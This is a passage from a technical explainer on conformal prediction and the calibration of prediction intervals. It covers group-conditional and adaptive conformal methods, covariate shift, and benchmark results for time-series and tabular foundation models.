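Lei and Wasserman apply the same idea to regions by dividing the input space into cells. The guarantee holds in each cell, and smaller cells bring it closer to conditional coverage. But the number of cells grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting each of eight inputs in half gives 256 cells, so 1,000 calibration cases leave about four per cell. The analyst would need at least 4,864 cases, spread evenly at 19 per cell, to make every interval finite.

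The gain also depends on how well the groups reflect differences in the errors. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) calibrated the uncertainty of predicted forces on atoms. Using separate thresholds for classes of atomic environment improved only modestly on a single threshold. Using a small neural network to vary the threshold smoothly matched the actual errors better, but removed the coverage guarantee.

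### Overlapping groups and shifts

Separate thresholds don't work when groups overlap, because a woman under 25 belongs to both "women" and "under 25". Barber and colleagues solve this by calculating a threshold for every group a case belongs to and using the largest. This guarantees coverage in every large enough group but can make the intervals much too wide.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, found a less wasteful method. They start from the fact that coverage is exactly 1 − α for almost every input value if and only if

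E[f(X) (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0

for every function f of the inputs. Here 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the outcome is inside its interval and 0 otherwise. They then require this only for a chosen family of functions. If the family contains only constants, the condition means average coverage. If f is 1 for women and 0 for men, it means correct coverage for women. If f gives older patients more weight, it means correct coverage in a population with more older patients.

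The method works as follows:

1. Choose the functions, for example a constant, an indicator for women and an indicator for patients under 25.
2. Calculate the scores of the calibration cases, such as their absolute errors.
3. For a new case, try a possible outcome and add its score to the calibration scores.
4. Fit a quantile regression that predicts the 1 − α quantile of the scores from the chosen functions.
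5. Include the outcome in the interval if its score is no larger than the fitted quantile.

This works because the regression minimizes the pinball loss. At the minimum, no small change to the coefficient for women can reduce the loss, so a share 1 − α of the women's scores must lie at or below the fitted quantile, give or take any scores exactly on it. The same is true of every other group in the family. Because the regression treats the new case like the others, exchangeability extends the result to it.

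For a family of K groups and n calibration cases, coverage in a group with population share π is at least 1 − α and, if the scores are continuous, at most

1 − α + K/((n + 1)π).

With 10 groups, coverage for a group that makes up 20% of cases could reach almost 100% with 1,000 calibration cases, but at most 95.5% with 10,000. A randomised version removes the excess over 1 − α and gives exactly 1 − α.

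Gibbs and colleagues tested the method on predictions of violent crime rates in US communities, with 650 training cases, 650 calibration cases and a target coverage of 90%. They averaged the results over 200 random splits. Split conformal prediction reached this target over all communities, but not when they weighted communities by the share of Black, White, Hispanic or Asian residents. The new method reached it under all four weightings.

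If the family has more adjustable coefficients than there are cases, the regression passes through every score and the interval includes every possible outcome. Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty for complexity. Coverage is then no longer guaranteed for every function in the family, but they can estimate how far it will deviate from the target level. In the crime data, they estimated undercoverage for communities with older residents and overcoverage for those with high incomes.

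The guarantee also has practical drawbacks. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) found that the method's prediction sets were much larger than optimal, partly because the guarantee is stronger. The method also has to update the regression for every new case. Fitting the regression just once, on the calibration set, was about 8,000 times faster in an experiment in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025). But this shortcut undercovers if the family has many coefficients relative to the number of calibration cases, for the same reason that ordinary quantile regression does. For a single threshold, using a slightly higher rank corrects the bias, but no equally simple correction is known for thresholds that vary with the inputs.

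### Local weighting

Another approach gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. For a 70-year-old patient, the prediction errors for other patients near 70 have the most influence on the interval width. The method uses a weighted quantile of the calibration errors and adjusts the quantile level to preserve the guarantee of average coverage. Its guarantee of conditional coverage is only approximate, but improves as the data grow.

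The method needs enough similar cases, which are hard to find when there are many inputs. If two inputs are independent and evenly distributed, a box that contains 10% of the cases spans 32% of each input's range. With eight inputs, it spans 75%, so the "neighbours" include most kinds of case. A narrower neighbourhood contains too few errors to estimate a 95% quantile, and the intervals become unstable or infinitely wide. In *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage*, Plassier, Fishkov and colleagues (2025) also report difficulties when inputs mix numbers and categories. They describe a variant that improves performance by measuring similarity with a random forest instead of distance.

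### Rectified scores

Plassier and colleagues propose a method that learns how the size of the errors varies and then applies ordinary split conformal prediction:

1. Divide the calibration set into two parts.
2. On the first part, train a model to predict the 1 − α quantile of the absolute error from the inputs. Call its prediction τ̂(x).
3. On the second part, divide each absolute error by τ̂(x) and take the usual ranked value r.
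4. Issue the interval ŷ ± r τ̂(x).

In the two-group example, a perfect τ̂ would be 1.96 for the first group and 5.88 for the second. The 95% quantile of the rescaled errors would then be 1 in both groups, so a single threshold of 1 would give each group 95% coverage.

This resembles the error scaling described earlier, but the second model predicts the quantile that determines coverage instead of the typical error. It also learns from held-out errors, so it still works if the main model has memorised its training data.

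Average coverage is guaranteed no matter how inaccurate τ̂ is, but conditional coverage depends on its accuracy. Plassier and colleagues show this in a simulation with a 90% coverage target, replacing a growing share of the true quantile with noise. The table gives coverage for the worst-covered 10% of cases.

| Share of noise in τ̂ | Coverage in the worst tenth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| One third | 84% |
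| Two thirds | 75% |
| All noise | 59% |

Rectifying the scores improved worst-slab coverage on every real dataset tested, with each of three kinds of score. The datasets had several outcomes per case, and the tests used 2,048 calibration cases. The method by Gibbs and colleagues gave competitive conditional coverage but was 200 to 100,000 times slower. Conformalized quantile regression also did well, so an analyst who already uses it may gain little from rectified scores.

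This method needs more data mainly because the extra split leaves fewer cases for setting the final threshold. The analyst can avoid the split by training τ̂ on cross-validated errors from the training set, but this requires fitting the main model several more times.

### What even coverage costs in width

Giving every group the same coverage can require wider intervals on average. In the opening example it made them narrower, but only compared with intervals of constant width, which are a poor choice when the noise varies. The narrowest intervals with 95% average coverage are ±2.30 in the first group and ±5.28 in the second. Their mean width is 7.58, and they cover 97.9% of the first group and 92.1% of the second. Covering 95% of each group increases the mean width to 7.84, about 3% more. Raising coverage requires a larger increase in width where the noise is greater, so a method that minimises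 average width will tend to undercover the noisiest cases.

Experiments show the same trade-off. Plassier and colleagues found that rectified scores gave smaller prediction sets for the median case but larger ones on average, because the hardest cases got much larger sets. In a benchmark of conformal methods on 12 datasets, Braun and colleagues found that better conditional coverage often came with larger sets. Comparing methods only by average set size therefore tends to favor those that cover difficult cases badly.

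Correcting coverage for one set of groups doesn't guarantee coverage for others, and local corrections often leave subgroup coverage gaps with pretrained tabular models. After the correction, the analyst should therefore repeat the group checks and ERT on cases that weren't used to choose the groups or fit the thresholds.

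## Forecasts over time and changing data

Every correction so far is estimated from past errors, so it works only as long as new errors resemble them. Suppose an analyst sets 95% intervals of ±1.96 standard deviations in a calm period, and the standard deviation of the errors then rises by half. The same intervals now cover only 81% of outcomes, and more calibration data from the calm period wouldn't help.

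Time order can break exchangeability even when the individual cases don't change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, describe how *The Washington Post* used conformalized quantile regression during the 2020 US presidential election to predict the vote in counties that had not yet reported. If counties reported in random order, those already counted would be representative of the rest. But small rural counties tend to report before large urban ones, and the east coast before the west. Gibbs and Candès repeated the exercise with about 3,000 counties ordered by time zone. The coverage of ordinary 90% conformal intervals dropped sharply whenever the count moved into a new time zone.

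### Testing by rolling forward

A fair test of a forecasting method uses only what the forecaster would have known at the time:

1. Choose a starting date, and fit and calibrate the model on data up to that date.
2. Issue intervals for the next H steps. The number of steps from the starting date to an outcome is the forecast's horizon.
3. Move the starting date forward, add the outcomes that have become known, and repeat until the end of the test period.

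A correction for ten-day forecasts can't use yesterday's forecast, because its outcome won't be known for another nine days. With a random split, later data can be used to correct earlier forecasts, which is impossible in real use.

The analyst should calculate coverage in three ways: over the whole period, within windows of consecutive forecasts, and at each horizon. Coverage over the whole period can match the target even when coverage in some windows or at some horizons is far from it. For example, if 95% intervals cover 99% of outcomes one day ahead and 91% ten days ahead, pooling equal numbers of forecasts from the two horizons gives 95%.

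Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, tested 80% intervals from three pretrained models on daily bike rentals in Washington. For forecasts one to four days ahead, coverage was between 78% and 80% over the whole period but sometimes fell below 60% within windows of 100 forecasts. The errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks. In an example from *conformalForecast* (2026), a paper on a software package, 90% intervals for New South Wales also had close to 90% coverage overall, but coverage over the latest 100 forecasts varied appreciably.

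Some fluctuation in coverage is due to chance. If 1,000 intervals have a true coverage of 95% and miss independently, the lowest coverage among ten separate windows of 100 averages about 91.4%. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses the largest deviation from the nominal level in any window of 100 or 250 forecasts, a measure that partly reflects this chance variation. Gibbs and Candès plot the coverage of a simulated series with independent misses next to the real one to show how much variation to expect. For one-step forecasts, the tests for clustered misses are a more formal check.

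### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès proposed a way to keep correcting the intervals as outcomes arrive. Adaptive conformal inference ranks past errors as split conformal prediction does, but it replaces the fixed α with a working value αₜ that changes after every forecast:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside its interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is a step size that the analyst chooses. The next interval uses the 1 − αₜ₊₁ quantile of the past errors.

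With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, one miss lowers the working α by 0.0095, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises it by 0.0005, which narrows the next interval slightly. Nineteen hits therefore offset one miss, which is the ratio of hits to misses at 95% coverage. The table shows the effect of several misses in a row if the past errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1.

| Misses in a row | Working α | Level of the next interval | Half-width |
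|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0500 | 95% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.0405 | 95.95% | 2.05 |
| 2 | 0.0310 | 96.9% | 2.16 |
| 3 | 0.0215 | 97.85% | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.0120 | 98.8% | 2.51 |
| 5 | 0.0025 | 99.75% | 3.02 |
| 6 | −0.0070 | Above 100% | Infinite |

An infinite interval always counts as a hit. After the sixth miss, the method produces 14 infinite intervals before the working α returns to zero.

The step size γ determines how fast the method reacts. With γ = 0.05, two misses in a row are enough to produce an infinite interval. If γ is very small, the method barely adapts. Gibbs and Candès show in a simplified model that the best γ grows with the square root of the typical change in the ideal α from one step to the next. Analysts rarely know the size of that change in advance. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments.

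Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks with 90% intervals and plotted coverage over windows of 500 trading days. They highlight four stocks because the fixed method clearly failed on them. It failed badly on the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage stayed within the range that chance would explain for all four stocks, and the method also did well on the other eight.

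Gibbs and Candès had computed the score by dividing each error by the predicted volatility. When they ranked the undivided errors instead, coverage swung much further from 90%, because the size of those errors changed too much for the method to adjust.

### What the long-run guarantee permits

For T forecasts, Gibbs and Candès prove that

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

This coverage guarantee holds for any model and any sequence of outcomes because the working α always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls below zero, the interval is infinite, so the outcome is a hit and the working α rises again. If it exceeds 1, the interval is empty, so the outcome is a miss and the working α falls. Each hit raises the working α by one fixed amount and each miss lowers it by another. Because the working α is bounded, the balance of hits and misses can't drift far from the target.

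With α₁ = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the bound is 96/T, or 0.96 percentage points for 10,000 forecasts and 9.6 points for 1,000. For 100 forecasts, it is too loose to be useful. The same argument gives a stricter limit on undercoverage because the working α starts only 0.05 above zero. T forecasts can produce at most 0.05T + 6 misses, or 56 in the first 1,000.

The guarantee permits much worse coverage over short periods. Suppose the errors keep shrinking and 500 outcomes in a row fall inside their intervals. The working α rises to 0.30, so the method issues 70% intervals. If the errors suddenly become large, 32 misses in a row can follow before an interval becomes infinite. Coverage over all 532 forecasts would still be 94%, even though the last 32 intervals all missed. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage is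 right only on average over the whole stream of data.

The guarantee doesn't limit width either. Suppose the method keeps ranking 1,000 errors from a calm period with a standard deviation of 1, and the standard deviation of new errors then doubles. The largest old error is typically about 3.4, and an interval of ±3.4 covers only 91% of the new outcomes. To reach 95% coverage, the method must make more than two fifths of its intervals infinitely wide. The analyst should therefore let recent errors replace old ones. In the stock experiment, Gibbs and Candès ranked only the errors from the latest 1,250 trading days.

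The method has two other weaknesses. It needs outcomes soon after each forecast, but with 30-day forecasts made daily, it has already issued 30 intervals before the first one can be checked. It also adjusts a single α for every case. Lai and Raskutti (2026), in *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*, point out that this is inefficient when some inputs make outcomes much harder to predict than others. Their version, which gives more weight to similar past cases, produced narrower intervals with valid long-run coverage.

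### When only the inputs have shifted

In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but outcomes still depend on the inputs in the same way. For example, a hospital may calibrate a blood pressure model on its own patients and then use it at a clinic whose patients are older. An analyst can correct the intervals for this shift before seeing any new outcomes.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give more weight to calibration cases that are more common in the new population. Let w(x) be how common the inputs x are among new cases divided by how common they are among calibration cases. For a new case with inputs x, the method works as follows:

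1. Give each calibration error the weight w(xᵢ) and the new case the weight w(x).
2. Divide all the weights by their total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Go through the errors from smallest to largest, adding up their weights, until the sum reaches 1 − α. Use that error as the half-width of the interval.

If the new case has more than a fraction α of the total weight, the calibration weights sum to less than 1 − α and the interval is infinite. With equal weights, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

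Suppose 80% of the hospital's patients are under 65, but only 50% of the clinic's are. The errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 8 mmHg for younger patients and 16 mmHg for older ones. Ordinary calibration at the hospital gives intervals of about ±20.3 mmHg, which cover only 89% of outcomes at the clinic. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones, so each older patient's error counts four times as much as a younger patient's. With these weights, the intervals widen to ±26.4 mmHg, and coverage at the clinic rises to 95%.

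Unequal weights make the result less stable. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of calibration cases as (Σw)²/Σw². For 1,000 hospital patients, this is 640, but it would be far smaller if the hospital had hardly any older patients.

The method requires three conditions:

- Outcomes must depend on the inputs in the same way as before. If the clinic's patients respond differently to the drug at the same age, weighting by age doesn't correct the error.
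- The calibration set must come from a population that includes every kind of new case.
- The analyst must know w(x), at least up to a constant factor, or estimate it well.

To estimate w(x), the analyst can train a classifier to distinguish new inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier assigns a case probability p of being new, its weight is p/(1 − p).

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, aiming for 90% coverage. They shifted the test inputs artificially and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits.

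| Test data and method | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| No shift, no weights | 90.2% |
| Shifted inputs, no weights | 82.2% |
| Shifted inputs, true weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted inputs, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Coverage varied more between splits with the weights than without a shift. For the true weights, the smaller effective sample fully explained the increase. The test was favourable because it had only five inputs and the artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression, one of the two classifiers, assumes. The other classifier, a random forest, gave the same average coverage but sometimes much longer intervals.

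### A 2026 comparison of online methods

When the size of the errors changes over time, weighting by inputs isn't enough, and the analyst has to learn from new outcomes. Cho and Matteson compared five ways of doing this. They applied them to forecasts by three pretrained models, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM, of bike rentals, the flow of the Colorado River, electricity demand in New York State and air pollution in Pasadena. Besides adaptive conformal inference, they tested:

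- **Quantile tracking**, which moves the interval's half-width up or down after each outcome instead of changing α.
- **EnbPI**, an ensemble method designed for data that are not exchangeable.
- **SPCI**, which extends EnbPI by predicting the quantiles of the next error from recent errors.
- **Volatility correction**, their own method, which forecasts the size of the next error.

The last method first divides each forecast error by the spread that the model predicted. In its simplest version, it then forecasts the variance of the next normalised error e with a formula from finance called GARCH:

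sₜ² = ω + a eₜ₋₁² + b sₜ₋₁².

The analyst estimates ω, a and b from past errors and multiplies the model's predicted spread by sₜ. Suppose ω = 0.05, a = 0.15 and b = 0.80, and the previous s was 1. After a normalised error of 1.5, the next interval is 9% wider, and after an error of 4, it is 80% wider. Adaptive conformal inference would make the same adjustment after either error if both were misses, because its update does not depend on how far an outcome fell outside its interval.

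Cho and Matteson measured coverage in every window of 100 consecutive forecasts and calculated its typical (root mean square) deviation from the 80% target. The second column of the table averages this local error over all 12 combinations of model and series. The other columns are for Chronos on electricity demand. All results are for forecasts one to four steps ahead.

| Method | Local error, average | Local error, electricity | Coverage, electricity | Median width relative to the model's own intervals |
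|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own intervals | 8.7 points | 8.0 points | 76.2% | 1.00 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 15.3 points | 15.4 points | 79.5% | 1.36 |
| Quantile tracking | 12.6 points | 11.9 points | 79.9% | 1.31 |
| EnbPI | 16.8 points | 15.9 points | 78.3% | 1.34 |
| SPCI | 14.6 points | 13.3 points | 77.7% | 1.26 |
| Volatility correction | 5.7 points | 5.7 points | 80.0% | 1.11 |

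Even perfect intervals with independent misses would have a local error of about 4 points, so the volatility correction came fairly close to the best possible result. Adaptive conformal inference brought whole-period coverage near 80%, as guaranteed, but its local coverage was less stable than that of the uncorrected intervals. This is possibly because the conformal methods ranked errors without dividing them by the model's predicted spread, which would discard information about which periods were harder to predict. Gibbs and Candès saw a similar loss of stability when the errors were not divided.

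The volatility correction's advantage has limits. For bike rentals, its intervals were 6% wider than Chronos's own and covered 82% of outcomes. On the pollution data, its local error at horizons of 9 to 16 steps was no better than that of Chronos's uncorrected intervals. For long-range forecasts of the river at the 95% level, adaptive conformal inference became competitive with it. Cho and Matteson were also testing their own method, although they report that trying other step sizes for adaptive conformal inference and quantile tracking didn't consistently bring either close to it.

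In a separate benchmark, *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), adaptive conformal inference reached the 90% coverage target over the whole test, while EnbPI and SPCI fell short.

### Two studies of time-series foundation models

The three models in that comparison are time-series foundation models, which forecast a new series without retraining. The results of two larger studies seem to conflict on how well calibrated such models are.

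In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested five models on six datasets. They forecast 64 steps ahead, moved the starting point forward by one, four or eight steps, and repeated this to the end of each series. They compared each of nine quantile levels, from 10% to 90%, with the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile. The calibration error is the average gap over the nine levels, with all 64 steps pooled. The baselines were ARIMA, a classical statistical model, and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset.

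| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2–1.5 points | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Shop sales, daily | 3.1–5.2 points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 3.1–5.0 points | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8–7.7 points | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Crime reports, daily | 1.4–3.5 points | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Patent filings, monthly | 15.4–25.9 points | 24.2 | 24.7 |

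The foundation models were better calibrated than the baselines on every dataset except patents, where all the models did badly and were overconfident. On the other datasets, the foundation models were not systematically overconfident or underconfident. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because the models' training rewards correct quantiles.

The foundation models' low errors are more convincing than their lead over ARIMA. On artificial data made of pure random noise, which ARIMA should handle almost perfectly, its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been. This suggests that the researchers computed ARIMA's intervals incorrectly.

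The glucose results also show that a model can be well calibrated without being accurate. The median forecasts missed by about six times the average change from one reading to the next, yet the calibration error was at most 5 points.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion. It evaluates 14 models on 55 dataset configurations at the same nine quantile levels, but it also calculates the calibration error separately at each horizon before averaging, so opposite errors at different horizons cannot cancel. The table shows six of the models.

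| Model | Form of the forecast | Pooled error | Average error by horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | Mixture of distributions | 4.8 points | 7.8 points |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 5.0 points | 8.0 points |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | Quantiles | 5.1 points | 8.0 points |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Quantiles | 7.4 points | 10.1 points |
| Chronos-T5-Base | Probabilities for ranges of values | 10.2 points | 12.4 points |
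| Sundial | Sampled future paths | 14.7 points | 16.8 points |

Across all models and datasets, the error measured separately at each horizon was on average 40% larger than the pooled error. Chance alone would make it somewhat larger, but the differences between horizons were statistically significant for 82% of the combinations that could be tested. Sundial's 80% intervals covered only 40% of outcomes.

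Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from their different measures and models. Adler and colleagues pooled the horizons, and all five of their models predict quantiles directly. They didn't test Sundial or Chronos-T5, which had the largest errors in the later study. For TiRex and Chronos-Bolt-Base, which both studies included, the pooled errors average 5.6 and 5.8 points over Adler and colleagues' six datasets, close to the 5.0 and 5.1 points in the later study. The studies also address different questions, since a model can be better calibrated than ARIMA and still be off by 8 points at a typical horizon.

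Forecasting further ahead makes the problem worse. The later study compared short and long forecasts on 21 dataset configurations. When the average forecast length increased from 49 to 737 steps, the average error by horizon rose from 7.3 to 14.4 points, and the error at the worst horizon from 13 to 30. Adler and colleagues found that models that forecast distant horizons by feeding their own predictions back in as data were consistently overconfident at those horizons. Their finding of no systematic overconfidence therefore applies only to forecasts of up to 64 steps.

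### Why one correction map can't repair every horizon

Quantile recalibration applies the same map from stated to corrected levels to every forecast, so it can correct an error that all horizons share, but not errors that have opposite signs at different horizons.

Suppose the stated 90% quantile lies above 97% of outcomes one day ahead and 83% ten days ahead. With equal numbers of forecasts at the two horizons, pooled coverage is 90%, so a map fitted to the pooled data does not change this quantile. If the predictive distributions and the outcomes are normal, using the stated 95.7% quantile instead would give the correct 90% coverage ten days ahead but raise coverage one day ahead from 97% to 99.4%. A lower quantile would bring one-day coverage closer to 90% but push ten-day coverage further below it.

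*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* proves that no single map can bring the average error by horizon below half the horizon gap, which is the difference between the average error by horizon and the pooled error. A higher quantile can't reduce coverage at any horizon, so every horizon that overcovers will still overcover by at least as much. A lower quantile likewise leaves every undercovering horizon at least as far below the target. In the example, the average error by horizon is 7 points and the pooled error is zero, so a single map must leave an average error of at least 3.5 points.

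In an extreme case, a small version of Moirai forecast hourly traffic speeds in Seattle with a pooled error of only 0.8 points but an average error by horizon of 9.8 points. The errors rose and fell with the hour of the day and reached 38 points. A driver who relied on the intervals for one hour would face the error for that hour. Recalibration on past data increased the average error by horizon on later data from 10.5 to 11.7 points.

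The study tested recalibration with isotonic regression on the 42 dataset configurations with enough data. Where a series had several forecast windows, the researchers fitted the recalibration map on the earliest 20% of them and tested it on the rest. On average, pooled error fell by 37%, but error by horizon fell by only 19%. The horizon gap grew by 24%. Models with large errors shared by all horizons improved the most. Pooled error fell by 51–62% for Sundial, TimesFM and the two Chronos-T5 models, but by only 9–24% for the Moirai and Chronos-Bolt models.

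When the researchers chose the calibration windows at random instead, pooled error fell by 67% and error by horizon fell by 35%. The random windows came from the same periods as the test windows, so they represented the test conditions better than past data could. An analyst who tested the correction this way would expect nearly twice the improvement that it achieves on future data.

Fitting a separate map for each horizon would remove the limit, but each map would need its own calibration cases. A daily forecast covering 48 hourly horizons adds one case per horizon each day, so collecting about 100 cases for each horizon takes over three months, and conditions may change before the analyst has enough.

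## What current tabular and language models achieve

Many users now get prediction intervals from a model they did not train. Tabular foundation models compute intervals from a table of past cases, while language models state them in answer to a question. In tests, uncorrected intervals from tabular models scored much better than those from language models.

### The TabReliBench results

The benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in October 2026 contains 81 regression tables from OpenML, a public collection of datasets. For each of five random splits of each table, they sampled up to 10,000 rows, gave every model half of them as training cases and tested the intervals on the rest.

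Seven foundation models gave predictive distributions for numerical outcomes: four versions of TabPFN, TabICLv2, TabDPT1.3 and Causilo. The comparison also included three older kinds of model:

- BART, a Bayesian model that adds up many small decision trees
- RealMLP, a neural network
- XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

Zhao and colleagues ran RealMLP and XGBoost both with fixed settings and with settings tuned to each dataset.

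The benchmark measured average coverage and worst-slab coverage, which is the lowest coverage in any large slice of the data. It defined a slab as a range or group of values of one input that contained at least a fifth of the cases. It searched for the worst slab in one half of the test set and measured that slab's coverage in the other half. The total coverage error is the sum of the two measures' absolute deviations from the nominal level.

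The table shows results for uncorrected intervals. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. The last two columns give each model's rank among the 12 models, averaged over the datasets. Models are ranked by the error in their average coverage, and 1 is the best possible rank.

| Model | Median R² | Median total coverage error, 90% level | Mean rank, 90% level | Mean rank, 95% level |
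|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causilo | 0.885 | 5.0 points | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.871 | 5.4 points | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.866 | 5.5 points | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| TabPFNv3.5 | 0.881 | 5.6 points | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| TabDPT1.3 | 0.888 | 5.8 points | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| TabPFNv2.5 | 0.864 | 6.1 points | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| TabPFNv3 | 0.869 | 6.1 points | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| BART | 0.846 | 9.8 points | 6.4 | 6.1 |
| RealMLP, tuned | 0.846 | 11.3 points | 8.3 | 8.3 |
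| RealMLP | 0.820 | 11.5 points | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| XGBoost, tuned | 0.736 | 23.7 points | 10.5 | 10.1 |
| XGBoost | 0.570 | 34.9 points | 10.8 | 10.4 |

The foundation models' average coverage was usually close to the nominal level, and their intervals were narrow. For TabPFNv3.5, TabICLv2 and Causilo, coverage in the worst slab was also close to the nominal level. BART's intervals were much wider and covered too many outcomes at the 90% level. At the 95% level, BART ranked close to the weakest foundation models on average coverage, so its main disadvantage was width. RealMLP's intervals could be as narrow as the foundation models' but covered fewer outcomes.

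XGBoost had the widest intervals and still undercovered severely. Its low R² suggests that the setup was partly responsible. It had to learn 199 quantiles in at most 256 rounds of tree building, so these results are weak evidence of what boosted trees can achieve with a better setup.

Chance could explain much of the foundation models' remaining error. For a table with 1,000 rows, 250 of the 500 test cases are used to measure coverage, and about 50 of those lie in the worst slab. Perfect 90% intervals would then miss the target by an average of 1.5 points over all 250 cases and 3.4 points in the slab, for a total of 4.9 points, which is close to the best models' medians. With 10,000 rows, the total would be only 1.5 points.

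### Accuracy, data size and ensembles

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. BART and the tuned RealMLP had the same median R², yet BART's 90% intervals contained more than 90% of outcomes and RealMLP's contained less. TabDPT1.3 had the highest R² of the seven foundation models but only the fifth-lowest total coverage error.

Across datasets, models predicted more accurately when the outcome depended strongly on the inputs, but coverage error was more closely linked to the number of training cases and the number of cases per input. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise users to check coverage directly, especially when they have few cases per input.

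The benchmark's design partly explains the link to training size. Each test set is as large as the training set, so small tables also give noisier coverage estimates, and even perfect intervals would appear to improve as the table grows.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to predict coverage error on a new dataset from properties such as its size, missing values and the shape of its outcome distribution. The predictions were poor, although similar predictions of accuracy were fairly good. A user therefore can't reliably tell from such properties whether a model's intervals will be calibrated on a new dataset.

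Larger ensembles do not reliably improve calibration either. A tabular foundation model usually averages several predictions, each from a differently prepared version of the same table. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of predictions from 1 to 32, the median CRPS improved for all seven models, with most of the gain at small to moderate ensemble sizes, but the largest gap between predicted and observed probabilities shrank for only three. For several models, coverage moved closer to 90% only as the intervals became wider.

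### Nine conformal corrections

Zhao and colleagues then applied nine conformal corrections to the seven foundation models and BART, at four nominal levels from 80% to 95%. Each correction therefore had 32 combinations of model and level. The results for average coverage were:

- Four versions of split conformal prediction and two methods with local weights clearly reduced the error in 24 to 27 combinations.
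- Rectified scores, and a method that first estimates a local threshold, did so in only 12.
- Posterior conformal prediction, which adapts to clusters of cases with similar errors, increased the error in 29.

None of the nine methods clearly reduced the error in the worst slab in more than 10 combinations. Split conformal prediction with absolute errors increased it in 30 combinations, probably because it replaces the model's varying interval widths with a constant width. At the 95% level, 44% of the intervals from posterior conformal prediction were infinite and therefore useless.

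Conformalized quantile regression brought BART's average coverage close to 90% and made its intervals considerably narrower. It had little effect on most foundation models because their coverage was already near the target. TabPFNv3 and TabPFNv2.5 had undercovered, so the correction widened their intervals.

The worst-slab results are less conclusive than they look. For a table with 1,000 rows, the worst slab in this experiment had only about 25 test cases, which gives a standard error of 6 points. A correction that removed a true shortfall of 3 points would lower the average measured error only from 5.4 to 4.8 points. Small improvements would be hard to detect, but nothing in the benchmark suggests that large ones are likely.

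Zhao and colleagues also gave the corrections an advantage by taking the calibration cases from the test half, which left the models all their training cases. Users normally have to take calibration cases from the training data.

### A study that found undercoverage

*Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (Park, Park and Chang, 2026) reports lower coverage for two of the same models, TabPFNv3 and TabICLv2. Each method received 1,536 cases in total and aimed for 95% coverage. The uncorrected models used all the cases for training, while the corrected models used 512 for training and the other 1,024 for conformal calibration.

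The table averages their nine artificial problems and shows each of their three real datasets separately.

| Data | Model | Uncorrected coverage | Corrected coverage | Increase in mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial problems | TabPFNv3 | 91.2% | 95.0% | 43% |
| Artificial problems | TabICLv2 | 94.3% | 95.1% | 11% |
| Journal citations | TabPFNv3 | 91.5% | 94.8% | 26% |
| Journal citations | TabICLv2 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 23% |
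| Anime ratings | TabPFNv3 | 88.5% | 95.0% | 26% |
| Anime ratings | TabICLv2 | 91.4% | 95.0% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | TabPFNv3 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 17% |
| Insurance claims | TabICLv2 | 93.8% | 95.1% | 11% |

The correction also made TabPFN's coverage more even on the artificial problems, where Park and colleagues knew the true distributions. Its average deviation of conditional coverage from 95% fell from 4.1 to 1.8 percentage points. For TabICL, which had undercovered less, it fell only from 2.6 to 2.5 points.

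More training data alone didn't reliably improve calibration. When Park and colleagues tripled the number of training cases from 512 to 1,536, TabPFN's uncorrected coverage on the artificial problems went from 91.4% to 91.2%, and TabICL's from 94.0% to 94.3%. On the anime ratings, coverage fell by about 2.5 percentage points for both models.

More calibration data brought corrected coverage closer to 95%, by almost exactly the amount that the Beta distribution predicts. With 307 calibration cases, TabPFN's corrected coverage on the artificial problems missed 95% by an average of 0.99 percentage points, compared with a predicted 0.98. With 1,024 cases, the average miss was 0.55 points, compared with a predicted 0.54.

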